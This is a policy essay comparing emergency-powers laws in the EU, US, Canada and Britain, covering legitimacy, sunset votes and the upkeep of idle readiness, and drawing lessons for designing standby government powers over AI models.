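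The European Parliament and Council of the European Union designed the *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act* (2024) this way. It covers crises that disrupt the movement of goods, services and people between member states. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Commission acted several weeks late, partly because nobody had planned for such a crisis and it was unclear which national authorities to call. The Act has applied since May 29, 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act has entered into force*, and has three modes.

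| Mode | How it begins | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency | It is the default | Governments and the Commission share early warnings and run simulations and exercises |
| Vigilance | The Council, which represents national governments, activates it for up to six months | Authorities monitor the supply chains of critical goods and services more closely |
| Emergency | The Commission proposes it and the Council activates it for six months | Emergency measures become available |

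EUR-Lex's *EU internal market emergency measures*, an official summary, explains that the Commission needs "concrete and reliable evidence" of a severe disruption before it proposes emergency mode. It must also assess which sectors are affected and the crisis's effects on society and the economy. The trigger thus requires a finding on listed facts, but it is broad because the drafters did not know what the next crisis would be.

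Emergency mode also requires approval from both the Commission and the Council. These approvals are less independent than they look, because a board of national representatives advises the Commission on whether the criteria are met, and ministers from the same governments then vote in the Council. This overlap probably makes agreement quicker, but the second approval adds little protection if all the governments share a mistaken view.

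Contingency mode may be the Act's most useful feature for AI law. Because it is always on, officials have a reason to exchange information and practice before any declaration. Vigilance mode lets them respond to a worrying sign without announcing a crisis. For AI, a similar middle level might require a developer to share its logs and keep staff ready to shut a model down.

The top level is weaker than the Commission first wanted. *How resilient will the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act be?*, an article in *Common Market Law Review*, notes that lawmakers rewrote the provisions that would have let the Commission force companies to prioritize certain orders. Milder powers are easier for governments to activate, but they may achieve less in a severe crisis.

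Graded levels can also fail if officials stop at the middle level because it looks like action. They may also leave that level in place for years, since the Council can extend vigilance measures repeatedly. An AI incident could become severe within hours, so a graded law should let officials activate the highest level without using the lower ones first.

The distance between trigger levels also matters. On October 27, 1997, American exchanges resumed trading after the first circuit breaker, and prices fell another 200 points within 24 minutes, triggering the second breaker, which closed the market for the day. Traders knew how close the second breaker was, and the Working Group reports that some believed at the time that this may have added to the selling.

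## How standby powers gain and lose legitimacy

A well-written trigger doesn't determine how long an emergency lasts or whether the public will accept an old law when officials use it. The main American law on ending emergencies is the National Emergencies Act of 1976, and most of its limits have failed. Canada and Britain wrote stricter laws. Canada first used its law after almost 34 years, and courts ruled that use unlawful. British ministers chose not to use theirs during the worst pandemic in a century.

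### The National Emergencies Act

By the early 1970s, the United States had been in a continuous state of emergency for forty years. The Senate set up a committee to end the one emergency Congress knew about, but the committee found that four were in effect. In its 1973 report, the committee warned that emergency statutes gave the president enough authority to "rule the country without reference to normal constitutional processes" (quoted in Glass, 2025, *Partisan Emergencies*, a law-review note on the Act).

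The National Emergencies Act grants no powers itself. It governs the declaration that activates powers in many other statutes. As Congress first wrote it, the process had five parts:

1. The president declares a national emergency, publishes the declaration, and names the statutes he intends to use.
2. He reports to Congress every six months on the money spent.
3. The declaration expires after a year unless he renews it.
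4. Congress meets every six months to "consider a vote" on ending the emergency.
5. Congress can end it at any time by a majority vote in both houses, without the president's signature.

The Act doesn't define a national emergency. An early House draft did, but a Senate committee removed the definition because it was too broad. The Act relies instead on the other statutes that grant emergency powers, and Glass finds their definitions vague and deferential to the president.

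The fifth part was the most important check, and the U.S. Supreme Court effectively ended it in 1983. In *INS v. Chadha*, the House had voted on its own to cancel an immigrant's permission to stay in the country. The Court held that Congress cannot change anyone's legal rights without sending a measure to the president to sign or veto. Congress then amended the Act to require a joint resolution to end an emergency, which the president can veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, so a president can now keep an emergency going with the support of 34 senators.

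For more than 40 years, Congress ignored the six-month reviews required by the National Emergencies Act. In the 1980s, a company argued that an emergency should end automatically if Congress skipped its review. A federal appeals court disagreed in *Beacon Products v. Reagan* (1987), holding that Congress had taken on the burden of acting to end an emergency, so skipping a review did not end one.

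Two attempts to end emergencies show how much *Chadha* matters. In February 2019, after Congress refused to fund a wall on the Mexican border, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for it. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, but Trump vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override the veto. In April 2023, Congress ended the COVID-19 national emergency, which was separate from the health secretary's declaration. It was the first emergency Congress had ended under the Act, and the resolution succeeded because President Biden was willing to sign it.

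### About fifty open emergencies

Sources seem to disagree on how many national emergencies are open. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counted 43 in testimony in May 2024 (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, 2024). Glass gives 51 for March 2025. The Preamble newsletter's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* gives 48. Trump declared another on August 26, 2026, over foreign equipment in the electricity grid (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Declares a National Emergency*, 2026). The current number is therefore probably about 50.

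The powers are just as hard to count. Goitein told the Senate that a declaration unlocks more than 130 statutory provisions, while Gene Healy of the Cato Institute, testifying beside her, said over 230. Diamond (2026) reports in *One Emergency After Another* that nearly 100 of the powers have no meaningful condition except the declaration.

Most of the emergencies are narrower than the word "emergency" suggests. Glass found that presidents declared 87 in 45 years and used 79 of them to impose economic sanctions on foreigners. The usual legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president block transactions and freeze property in response to a foreign threat.

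But these emergencies rarely end. The average one has lasted about a decade. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, and the president renewed it in November 2025. In September 2026, Trump extended the emergency over the attacks of September 11, 2001, for the 25th year in a row, according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*. He explained that "the terrorist threat continues". The Biden administration used the same words in its 2024 notice, which is reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Declarations of Future National Emergencies*.

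The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act*, a list of every declaration to June 2026, shows how mechanical renewal has become:

- President Obama cancelled the substance of an Iraq emergency in 2014 but left the emergency itself in place. Trump renewed it in May 2026.
- An emergency over Iranian oil lapsed for two months in 2018 because the renewal came late. The president then renewed it as if nothing had happened.
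- An emergency over Russian uranium did expire after a year without renewal, in 2013, but Obama had already declared a replacement.

It is easier for a president to renew a sanctions emergency than to let it lapse, which undercuts the yearly renewal requirement's purpose of making presidents reconsider. A president can renew the emergency by signing a notice, but has to explain a lapse to Congress and to allies.

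Declarations have also become more frequent. WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate* gives totals for each president, using Brennan Center data from 2025.

| President | Emergencies declared | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 14 in eight years | 1.8 |
| Barack Obama | 12 in eight years | 1.5 |
| Donald Trump, first term | 13 in four years | 3.3 |
| Joe Biden | 11 in four years | 2.8 |
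| Donald Trump, second term | 8 in less than a year | More than 8 |

Diamond's figures, published by Lawfare in April 2026, count executive orders and proclamations that contain the word "emergency" or "emergencies". They leave out the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which makes them a better guide to domestic use. In the first year of his second term, Trump issued about as many of these documents as any earlier president had in a full four or eight years in office. At that pace he would issue six and a half times the average for a presidential term this century. The rate was similar to that in the first months of COVID-19, although no comparable crisis had occurred.

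The method is crude because a word search counts minor orders along with major ones and misses the emergency powers that agencies use at the president's direction. The projection also assumes that later years will be as busy as an unusually busy first year, though Diamond finds that even without the first month, Trump would exceed the combined total of Obama, Biden and his own first term. The center that compiled the data, where Diamond works, studies environmental law and opposes many of these orders. Still, the gap is too large for the method alone to explain.

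A standby power can also expand while unused, as the technology it covers changes. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the president take over or close wire and radio facilities in an emergency. Franklin Roosevelt was the last president to use this power, during the Second World War, when most households had no telephone. Goitein warned that a president could now arguably use it to control internet traffic in the United States. Congress never voted for that power, and an AI statute that refers to "computing facilities" or "automated systems" could widen in the same way.

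### Old statutes and new uses

Glass separates three questions a court might ask about a declared emergency: whether the emergency exists, whether the law allows the measures taken, and whether the emergency is a pretext. Courts readily decide whether the law allows the measures but usually avoid the other two questions. They tend to treat the existence of a national emergency as a political question, meaning one for elected officials to decide.

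In February 2025, President Trump used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to announce tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China, citing emergencies over illegal drugs. In April he declared an emergency over the trade deficit and announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on almost every trading partner. No president had used IEEPA for tariffs before. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the law does not allow tariffs.

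The government based its tariffs on two words in IEEPA, which lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. The majority answered that "regulate" does not ordinarily include taxing, that none of the eight verbs listed with it gives a power to raise revenue, and that Congress mentions tariffs explicitly when it authorizes them. The majority did not rule on whether the drug trade or the trade deficit was a real emergency.

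The six justices in the majority disagreed about how suspicious a court should be of a new use of an emergency power. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts and two others applied the major questions doctrine, as in the 2021 eviction case. The doctrine requires clear authorization from Congress for the most significant actions. Roberts found it "telling" that nobody had used IEEPA to impose tariffs since 1977. Justice Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting with two others, thought tariffs were a normal way to regulate imports and the authorization was already clear.

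Roberts's remark is a warning to anyone drafting a power that may go unused for decades, because its first use will be unfamiliar. But he was objecting to a new reading of the law. If a statute plainly allowed an official to order a named developer to suspend a model, the government would have a good answer to both groups in the majority, even if no official had ever given such an order.

The energy emergency raises a harder question, which is whether the emergency exists. Trump declared it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, citing insufficient energy production. Grist's *Trump vowed to stop an 'energy emergency'* notes that American oil and gas output were both near record highs. The administration was also trying to stop new wind farms, which Diamond considers hard to reconcile with a shortage. Trump renewed the emergency in January 2026 without giving a new reason.

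Agencies have used Trump's energy emergency declaration to keep coal plants open and to shorten environmental reviews. The declaration also allowed the use of a Defense Production Act waiver that removes the usual limits on subsidies. Harvard EELP's *One Year of Trump’s ‘Energy Emergency’ in Context and in Court* concludes that the fast-tracked reviews and the coal orders depart sharply from past practice and have a shaky legal basis.

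The clearest defeat so far concerns the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. Its owner planned to close it, but Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered it to stay open, at a net cost to ratepayers of almost $300 million. The state's utility commission and the regional grid operator denied that there was a shortage. In September 2026, an appeals court blocked the order and called Wright's claim of an emergency "unpersuasive".

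That court could check the facts against the statute, because Wright acted under a section of the Federal Power Act that describes which kinds of shortage count. States challenging the president's own declaration have no such description to rely on. About a dozen have sued anyway, and the court scheduled their argument for October 20, 2026. If they win, a court will have reviewed whether a national emergency exists, which judges have avoided doing for decades. Drafters of an AI law can avoid depending on the outcome by writing the required facts into the trigger.

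### Canada's first use after 34 years

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 replaced the War Measures Act, which the government had used during a separatist kidnapping crisis in 1970 to arrest almost 500 people. Parliament wanted a law that would be hard to abuse. To declare a national emergency, the cabinet needs reasonable grounds to believe that one exists and that no other Canadian law can deal with it. It must put the declaration to both houses within seven sitting days, and either house can end it. A public order emergency expires after 30 days unless the government extends it. The government must set up an inquiry within 60 days of the emergency's end.

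Canada first used its Emergencies Act on February 14, 2022. Truck drivers and other protesters against vaccine rules had occupied the center of Ottawa for more than two weeks, and others had blocked border crossings. Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency, banned certain gatherings, made towing companies remove vehicles, and let banks freeze protesters' accounts without a court order. The House of Commons confirmed the declaration by 185 votes to 151. Police cleared Ottawa, and Trudeau revoked the emergency on February 23, while the Senate was still debating it.

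The Act was thus still usable after three decades. It took four more years to settle whether the government had used it lawfully, and official findings on that question conflict.

- In February 2023, the inquiry under Justice Paul Rouleau concluded that the government had met the legal threshold. He said he reached this conclusion with reluctance, and that reasonable people could disagree.
- In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the decision was unreasonable and that some of the measures violated rights to free expression and against unreasonable search.
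- In January 2026, the Federal Court of Appeal rejected the government's appeal.

Much of the dispute was about what counts as a "threat to the security of Canada". The Act requires such a threat, and takes its definition from an older law that governs the country's intelligence service. That law was written for spies and terrorists, and it refers to serious violence. The intelligence service did not think the protests met the definition. Rouleau accepted that the cabinet could reach its own view on wider evidence, but the courts held that economic disruption was not enough and that the evidence of violence was too weak. Rouleau recommended removing the borrowed definition from the Act.

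AI law could easily repeat this mistake by borrowing a definition from a cybersecurity or export statute. The definition may work well for years in its original setting, and no one may notice that it doesn't fit AI until the first emergency.

Canada's compulsory inquiry worked much better than the American six-month reviews. Rouleau held public hearings, questioned the prime minister, and published his findings within a year. The government had to hold the inquiry, whereas Congress could neglect its reviews without consequence. But neither the inquiry nor the courts could help the protesters while the powers were in force. If a government stopped a developer's AI model under similar powers, the developer would need a ruling within days or a right to compensation afterwards.

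### Why Britain passed over its own law

Part 2 of Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers even broader powers, with strict limits in return. In an emergency, they can make regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, but only if the need is urgent and existing law is inadequate or too slow. Regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses approve them, and Parliament can amend them. They expire within 30 days, though ministers can make them again.

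COVID-19 looked like the kind of emergency the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 was written for, but ministers chose to pass a new law. Jacob Rees-Mogg, then Leader of the House of Commons, explained in March 2020 that the government had known about the problem early enough to legislate. Its lawyers therefore doubted that the situation met the Act's conditions, and feared that the courts might strike down regulations made under it.

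The government could legislate quickly because officials had already drafted a bill for a flu pandemic, following a 2016 pandemic exercise called Cygnus. They adapted the draft to the new virus. The Coronavirus Bill was more than 300 pages long. The government introduced it on March 19, the Commons passed it in one day without a formal vote, and it became law on March 25.

The draft bill arguably undermined the standby power, because the 2004 Act applies only when ordinary lawmaking is too slow, and a finished draft makes lawmaking much faster. A country that prepares both may therefore be unable to use the standby power lawfully.

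Critics suspected a less respectable motive, that ministers disliked the 2004 Act's close supervision. The way ministers imposed the lockdown in England gives this some support. They used neither the 2004 Act nor the Coronavirus Act, but regulations under a 1984 public-health law, which let them act first and get Parliament's approval later. The Commons did not debate and approve those regulations until May 4, almost six weeks after they took effect.

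Strict limits on one power do little if officials can use another with weaker limits. A president could avoid the safeguards in a carefully written AI statute if the Defense Production Act or IEEPA allowed the same result. Congress could make the new law the only authority for orders to halt a model, but it would have to say so clearly.

### A draft bill as an alternative

The British experience suggests an alternative to standby powers. Officials could draft an AI emergency bill now, keep it up to date, and ask the legislature to pass it only when an emergency comes.

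| | Standby power | Draft bill kept ready |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Canada's powers took effect within a day or so of the declaration | Britain's bill took six days to become law |
| Consent | The legislators who agreed may have left office long ago | Current legislators agree before the power exists |
| Fit | The wording may be decades old | Officials can revise it until the day they introduce it |
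| Scrutiny in advance | Public debate when the law passes | Often none, since governments rarely publish such drafts |
| Main danger | Misuse, or use for a purpose nobody intended | Deadlock, or a legislature too frightened to read the bill |

A bill drafted in advance but passed only when an emergency arrives has a stronger claim to legislators' consent than a standby power, but the advantage is smaller than it first appears. Members of Parliament had four days to read the Coronavirus Bill before the Commons passed it, and few wanted to oppose it as hospitals filled. Legislators debating a standby power in a quiet year can take their time, invite the affected companies to object, and consider how their opponents might use the power.

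How quickly a draft bill can become law depends heavily on the political system. A British government with a secure majority can pass a bill in a week, while the U.S. Congress let most of the Defense Production Act lapse in 2025 despite plenty of warning. An American draft bill might be useful for a slow danger, such as a steady rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks, but it would pass too late to stop a model that was copying itself to new servers that afternoon.

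The two approaches also work well in sequence. A short standby power could let officials act for, say, 21 days while the legislature considers a prepared bill to replace it. Goitein similarly described the purpose of emergency powers as a temporary boost until the emergency passes or there is time to change the law. The standby power would need to cover only the first few weeks, so its drafters could make it narrow.

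### Three theories of emergency power

Legal scholars disagree about whether law can control emergencies at all. They developed their main theories in the years after September 11, with terrorism in mind.

Bruce Ackerman of Yale argued in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004) that an executive should act alone only until the legislature can meet. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for a couple of months, but each further extension would need a larger majority: 60 percent, then 70, then 80. Real emergencies would win broad support at first, and the rising threshold would make it steadily harder to make them permanent. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, in which extensions after the first need 60 percent.

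Recorded votes suggest that this would work against contested emergencies. Trump's 2019 border emergency would have failed at the first vote because majorities in both houses opposed it. Canada's declaration won 55 percent of the votes cast, enough to start an emergency but not to extend it. The sanctions emergencies could not easily have lasted for decades, so Congress would have had to write permanent sanctions laws, as Ackerman would want.

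At 80 percent, a little over a fifth of the legislature can end emergency powers while the emergency is still real. COVID-19 divided American politicians within months, while the virus was still killing thousands of people a week. An AI developer under an emergency order would have the money and strong reasons to lobby for the few votes needed to end it. The escalator seems best suited to orders that should last weeks and, unless permanent legislation follows, a poor choice for a danger that could last years.

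Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule doubt that the design of emergency powers laws matters much. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) and *The Executive Unbound* (2011), they argue that legislators and judges lack the information and the will to restrain the executive in a crisis. In their view, political pressures restrain a president instead, above all the need to keep the public's trust. They think laws like the National Emergencies Act do little, and they don't see this as a great loss.

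Congress's behavior since 1976 strongly supports Posner and Vermeule's argument, but the courts' recent behavior is harder for them to explain. The tariffs were the centerpiece of Trump's economic policy, yet he signed an order ending many of them the day he lost in court. Posner and Vermeule could reply that a decades-old trade deficit was not a crisis, and that the tariffs had still run for most of a year. They could also point to Canada, where the courts ruled long after the emergency powers had ended.

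Britain provides better evidence against them, because COVID-19 was a crisis by anyone's standard. Ministers said they avoided the 2004 Act partly because they feared the courts. The legal limit led them to use a different law, but it didn't stop the lockdown. Legal limits probably influence which power officials choose more than whether they act.

In *Chaos and Rules* (2003), Oren Gross worried that emergency statutes contaminate ordinary law, because each use becomes a precedent for the next. He would rather have officials break the law when they think it necessary, admit it openly, and ask the public to approve or punish them afterwards. Approval could come through an indemnity law, a pardon, or an election. Gross wanted officials to be unsure of the outcome, because an official who may go to prison will think harder before acting.

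President Truman came close to this in 1952, when he seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. No statute allowed the seizure, but he reported it to Congress and invited it to overrule him. The example is imperfect because he also claimed authority under the Constitution. Congress did nothing, and within two months the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him.

Gross's theory depends on the public judging officials' illegal acts afterwards, and legislatures usually avoid doing so. It would work badly in an AI emergency. A developer would probably ask a court to suspend an order that had no legal basis, and might succeed within hours. The risk of punishment would also deter careful officials, and might deter reckless ones less. Swiss officials hesitated to use an entirely legal plan for Credit Suisse, and similar officials would be unlikely to risk prison to stop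 a model on uncertain evidence. But Gross is right that officials should account publicly for what they did, and Canada's compulsory inquiry provides for this without requiring anyone to break the law.

### Keeping consent alive in quiet years

Most of these limits apply only after an emergency is declared. If a power goes unused for decades, there also needs to be some way to renew consent to it during that time.

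A sunset vote is the most familiar way to keep a standby power legitimate, but the Defense Production Act's many renewals show that Congress can extend a power without examining it. The sunset clause in the main export-control law did not produce a debate about export controls either. Congress repeatedly let the law lapse, and presidents responded by declaring national emergencies to keep its rules in force. The Brennan Center lists six such declarations. The last was made in August 2001, and the president was still renewing it in August 2025.

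A sunset date for an AI power should therefore come with a separate vote on renewal, away from any government funding deadline. The vote should also take place well before the power expires, so that a delay in Congress doesn't cause the power to lapse.

Officials could report on standby powers even in years without an emergency, which would take relatively little work. Current American law requires reports on emergencies only while they are in force, so nobody has to account for unused powers. Healy told the Senate that presidents had never used nearly 70 percent of their emergency powers. An annual report on an AI power could cover whether officials had considered making a finding to invoke it, whether they had practiced giving an order, and whether the statute's wording still matched the technology. Checking the wording each year might have revealed decades ago that the 1934 communications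 law was out of date.

The report might go unread. A legislature could make the power lapse if the report doesn't arrive, but a government that disliked the power could then end it by not writing one. It would be safer for an independent auditor, such as the US Government Accountability Office, to write the report.

Officials can also publish their plans. The White House keeps a set of secret draft orders, called presidential emergency action documents, ready for a president to sign in a catastrophe. There were about 56 around 2021. Secrecy may make sense for a nuclear attack, but for AI, a government could publish a draft order with the company's name left blank, so that developers could object to impossible demands and a court could see what Congress had been told to expect. Some details would have to stay confidential, such as how officials would detect a developer hiding a model.

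The most ambitious device is automatic expiry unless the legislature approves. U.S. Representative Steve Cohen, a Tennessee Democrat, proposed it in June 2025 in the *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025* (H.R. 3908).

| | Current law | H.R. 3908 |
|---|---|---|
| First approval | None | Ends after 20 days on which Congress sits, unless Congress approves the emergency and each power used |
| Renewal | The president signs a notice each year | The president and Congress must both agree each year |
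| Maximum length | None | Five years |
| Reports | Spending, every six months | Status and actions, every three months |
| Repeat declarations | Allowed | Barred for the rest of the president's term if Congress did not approve |
| Draft emergency orders | Secret | Congressional committees receive them |

Under the bill, an emergency would end unless a majority of both houses voted to continue it. At present, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. To speed the vote, committees would lose control of the resolution after a short period, and the Senate could not amend it. The president could still act at once, before Congress voted.

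The 2019 border emergency would not have survived a congressional approval vote. The energy emergency might well have, since the Senate voted 52 to 47 against ending it in February 2025. Approval votes restrain a president whom Congress opposes, but they do much less when his party controls both houses and supports him.

The bill also exempts emergencies based only on IEEPA and sanctions laws. If future emergencies resemble the 87 that Glass counted, roughly nine in ten would be exempt. The tariff emergencies would probably have been exempt, as would the new electricity grid emergency, which is based on IEEPA according to Mondaq's *Trump Issues IEEPA Executive Order Addressing Risks Of Foreign-Produced Bulk-Power Equipment*. The exemption spares Congress dozens of votes a year on sanctions that few members oppose. It would also let a president avoid the new rules by finding a foreign source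 for a threat, which would not be difficult in many AI emergencies.

The 20-day limit is weak too, because it counts only days on which each house sits. It could last well over a month, and each house controls its own calendar. In March 2025, House leaders blocked votes on the tariffs by passing a rule that the remaining days of the session would not count for that purpose. A majority that wanted to protect an emergency could try something similar with H.R. 3908, which recognizes each house's right to change its rules. A limit based on ordinary calendar days would be harder to manipulate.

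The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Diamond expects Trump to veto any such limit, so a new approval rule is more realistic for a new power than for the old ones. Ilya Somin, a law professor who helped bring the tariff case, was still calling for reform in November 2026. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), he complains that presidents treat these powers as blank checks.

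H.R. 3908 also shows why legislation kept ready for later needs checking. Several of its clauses, including the exception for sanctions, refer to the date on which Congress enacts the "Congressional Power of the Purse Act", an earlier bill whose name seems to have been left in when someone copied the text. An AI emergency bill kept in reserve for ten years would need someone to check it for similar leftover references before an emergency.

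## How capacity is kept or lost while a power is idle

A power can be valid and widely accepted and still fail because nobody has maintained the means to use it. Readiness has five parts, which decay in different ways, and money restores some faster than others.

| Part | What officials need on the day of activation | American case |
|---|---|---|
| People | Trained staff, and outside experts they can call in | National Defense Executive Reserve |
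| Information | Current records of what exists and who holds it | Selective Service System |
| Supplies | Working equipment that is already in place | Strategic National Stockpile |
| Contracts | Companies that have agreed in advance to help | Civil Reserve Air Fleet |
| Practice | Experience of making the decisions and carrying them out | The Crimson Contagion exercise |

### People: an executive reserve on paper

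The Defense Production Act lets the government sign up business executives and other experts who would take senior federal posts in a national defense emergency. This National Defense Executive Reserve costs little, because its members stay in their ordinary jobs until the government calls them.

GAO's *National Defense Executive Reserve Program* (1983) found that the reserve had few members, little money and, in most units, no regular training. The central database of members was inaccurate and incomplete, so officials might not have known whom to call. FEMA, which ran the program, had recently updated the regulations, issued new identity cards and begun a training plan. An office can take these steps by itself, but getting busy executives to train every year is much harder.

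The reserve still exists. *National Defense Executive Reserve (NDER)*, a recruitment page from the Department of War (the Defense Department's newer name), invites senior civilian experts to express interest by email. H.R. 7688, the bill to revise the Defense Production Act, would rework the program. According to the Congressional Research Service, the bill would let private citizens with "unique expertise" volunteer, train and work temporarily for the government. Reserve units could also advise the bill's proposed subcommittee on emerging technology.

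### Information: the draft list

The Selective Service System keeps a list of men whom the United States could draft. The country has relied on volunteers since 1973, but President Carter brought registration back in 1980, and the agency has maintained the list for more than four decades since. It cannot activate the draft itself. Its *Strategic Plan 2026-2030* (2026) explains that the agency supplies people to the military only when Congress and the president authorize it.

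The draft registration list has depended on young men registering themselves. In December 2025, Congress directed the Selective Service System to register them automatically using other federal records. The agency submitted a proposed rule in March 2026 and planned to start in December 2026 (Military Times, *Automatic registration for US military draft-eligible men to begin in December*, 2026). Supporters said the change would save money (Washington Examiner, *US to automatically register eligible men for military draft starting in December*, 2026).

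Automatic registration should also make the list more complete. Self-registration works only if people remember to do it, and a draft that nobody under 50 has experienced is easy to forget. But the new list will contain any errors in the records it is built from, and a complete list would not prove that the agency could run a draft. The Selective Service System's *Annual Report to Congress* (2026) describes 2025 as a year of "strengthened mission readiness", but this is a self-assessment.

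### Supplies: the masks of 2009

The Strategic National Stockpile holds medicines and equipment for health emergencies. During the 2009 flu pandemic it sent out 85 million N95 respirators, the close-fitting masks that protect medical staff, according to The Press Democrat's *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*. The Washington Examiner's *Federal stockpile of N95 masks was depleted under Obama and never restocked* gives the number used as 100 million. The manufacturers' trade group and a federally backed task force both urged the government to replace the masks, but the government had not substantially rebuilt the supply when COVID-19 arrived.

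Officials had reasons for this. Congress had paid for the protective gear with emergency funding, and the stockpile's regular budget was only about $600 million a year. The Fiscal Times' *Number of the Day* (2020) reports that officials gave priority to lifesaving drugs and equipment. GAO found that, excluding COVID-19 funding, the health department committed nearly $5 billion to the stockpile from fiscal year 2015 through 2021, mostly to prepare for anthrax and smallpox.

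The stockpile also tended to buy less of anything normally sold elsewhere. That is sensible when one city has an emergency, since hospitals can order masks from their usual suppliers, but it fails when every hospital needs masks at once. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023) adds that hospitals kept little in storage to save money and that states had no stockpiles of their own, so each was relying on someone else to hold the reserve.

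The planning documents were out of date too. The law required a yearly review of the stockpile's contents, but officials had last completed one in 2016. The latest strategy sent to Congress covered 2017 and 2018, and its list of contracts did not specifically include protective equipment.

Between March 11 and March 24, 2020, the stockpile shipped about 90 percent of its relevant inventory, including about 12 million N95 masks, roughly a seventh of the 85 million from 2009. The inspector general judged that staff had followed their procedures effectively, so the failure was in what the warehouses held. A legislature could reduce this risk by requiring an agency to replace whatever it uses within a fixed time and giving it regular funding to do so.

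### Contracts: airlines on call

The Civil Reserve Air Fleet gives the military extra transport planes without the cost of owning them. Airlines pledge aircraft by contract, and in return the Defense Department gives them peacetime business, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*. Only members can bid for this work. To compete for international military business, an airline must commit at least 30 percent of its eligible passenger aircraft and 15 percent of its eligible cargo aircraft, according to FreightWaves' *Defense Department conscripts 6 airlines for Afghanistan evacuation*.

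The Civil Reserve Air Fleet dates from 1951 and operates under Title I of the Defense Production Act. On August 22, 2021, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin activated it for the evacuation of Afghanistan, and six airlines took part. This was the third activation in 70 years, after the Gulf War and the Iraq War. The Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation* (2021) describes the legal basis for the 2021 activation.

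The arrangement has lasted because the aircraft and crews work every day for paying customers, so they do not deteriorate while the power is idle. The airlines also agreed to their duties in advance and received something in return, which leaves less to dispute in a crisis. Three activations are a small sample, and the one in 2021 mainly moved civilians.

### Practice: an exercise that came too late

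In August 2019, the health department ran a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which federal agencies and several states responded to an imaginary outbreak of avian flu. Participants were unsure which agency was responsible for what. The exercise also showed that manufacturers could not meet the demand for protective equipment, that countries would keep supplies for their own citizens, and that restocking would be difficult because the United States depended on foreign factories.

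All of this happened a few months later. The department's preparedness office circulated its findings in January 2020, the month of the first reported American COVID-19 cases, and agencies did not have time to act on them. Official reviews of the 2009 flu pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic had already given some of the same warnings, including the need to make protective equipment in the United States. Exposing a weakness through an exercise does little good unless someone has the money and the duty to fix it.

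Practice can also prepare people for the wrong emergency. In the almost two decades before COVID-19, most federal pandemic exercises were about flu. Planners assumed that they could recognize infected people by their symptoms, so the country lacked the tests to find people who carried COVID-19 without symptoms. The FDIC's bridge-bank exercises, by contrast, matched the bank failures of 2023.

### What upkeep is worth

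A simple calculation can help a legislature decide how much to spend on an idle power:

*Yearly value = chance of emergency × readiness × avoidable loss − upkeep*

Readiness is the share of the avoidable loss that the agency would prevent. In an invented example, the chance of an emergency is 3 percent a year, readiness is 0.6, the avoidable loss is $50 billion, and upkeep costs $200 million a year. The expected benefit is 0.03 × 0.6 × $50 billion, or $900 million a year, and the net value after upkeep is $700 million a year.

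Now suppose that the agency stops practicing and readiness falls by 15 percent each year, while upkeep stays the same.

| Years without practice | Readiness | Expected benefit | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | $900 million | $700 million |
| 5 | 0.27 | $399 million | $199 million |
| 9 | 0.14 | $208 million | $8 million |
| 10 | 0.12 | $177 million | −$23 million |

After about ten years, the agency costs more than it is worth, but the accounts would not show this because its budget would look the same as before. Over the decade, the decline in readiness would reduce the agency's benefit by an average of about $420 million a year. If exercises kept readiness at 0.6, the legislature could therefore more than double the upkeep to pay for them and still have a net gain.

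The response needs all five parts to work. If each independently has a 90 percent chance of working, readiness is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. If one part has only a 10 percent chance, as the mask supply might have had, readiness drops to about 0.07. The expected benefit would then be about $98 million, less than half the upkeep, even with the other four parts at 90 percent. An agency should usually spend its next dollar on its weakest part.

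The chance of an emergency is the least certain number. With readiness at 0.6, the spending pays for itself if that chance is at least 0.67 percent a year, or about once in 150 years. People who disagree widely about the danger could therefore agree on the budget, as long as they all put the chance at or above that level.

### The five parts in AI institutions

The main American and British bodies that test frontier models are the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). They have evaluated models before release, sometimes together. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock put AISI's funding at roughly ten times CAISI's. But most frontier developers are American, so the British government could not directly order most of them to stop, even though its institute is better funded.

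Governments struggle to recruit AI experts, partly because AI companies can pay many times a government salary and partly because federal hiring is slow. Two successive British governments have made recruiting researchers from frontier companies a performance target for AISI. For the United States, Winter and Bullock suggest a "reserve corps" of private experts for emergencies, and changes to a staff-exchange law so that agencies could borrow people from companies. The executive reserve's history suggests that such a corps would need regular training and an accurate list of members. It would also need rules on conflicts of interest, because many of the best-qualified experts would work for the company under investigation or a competitor.

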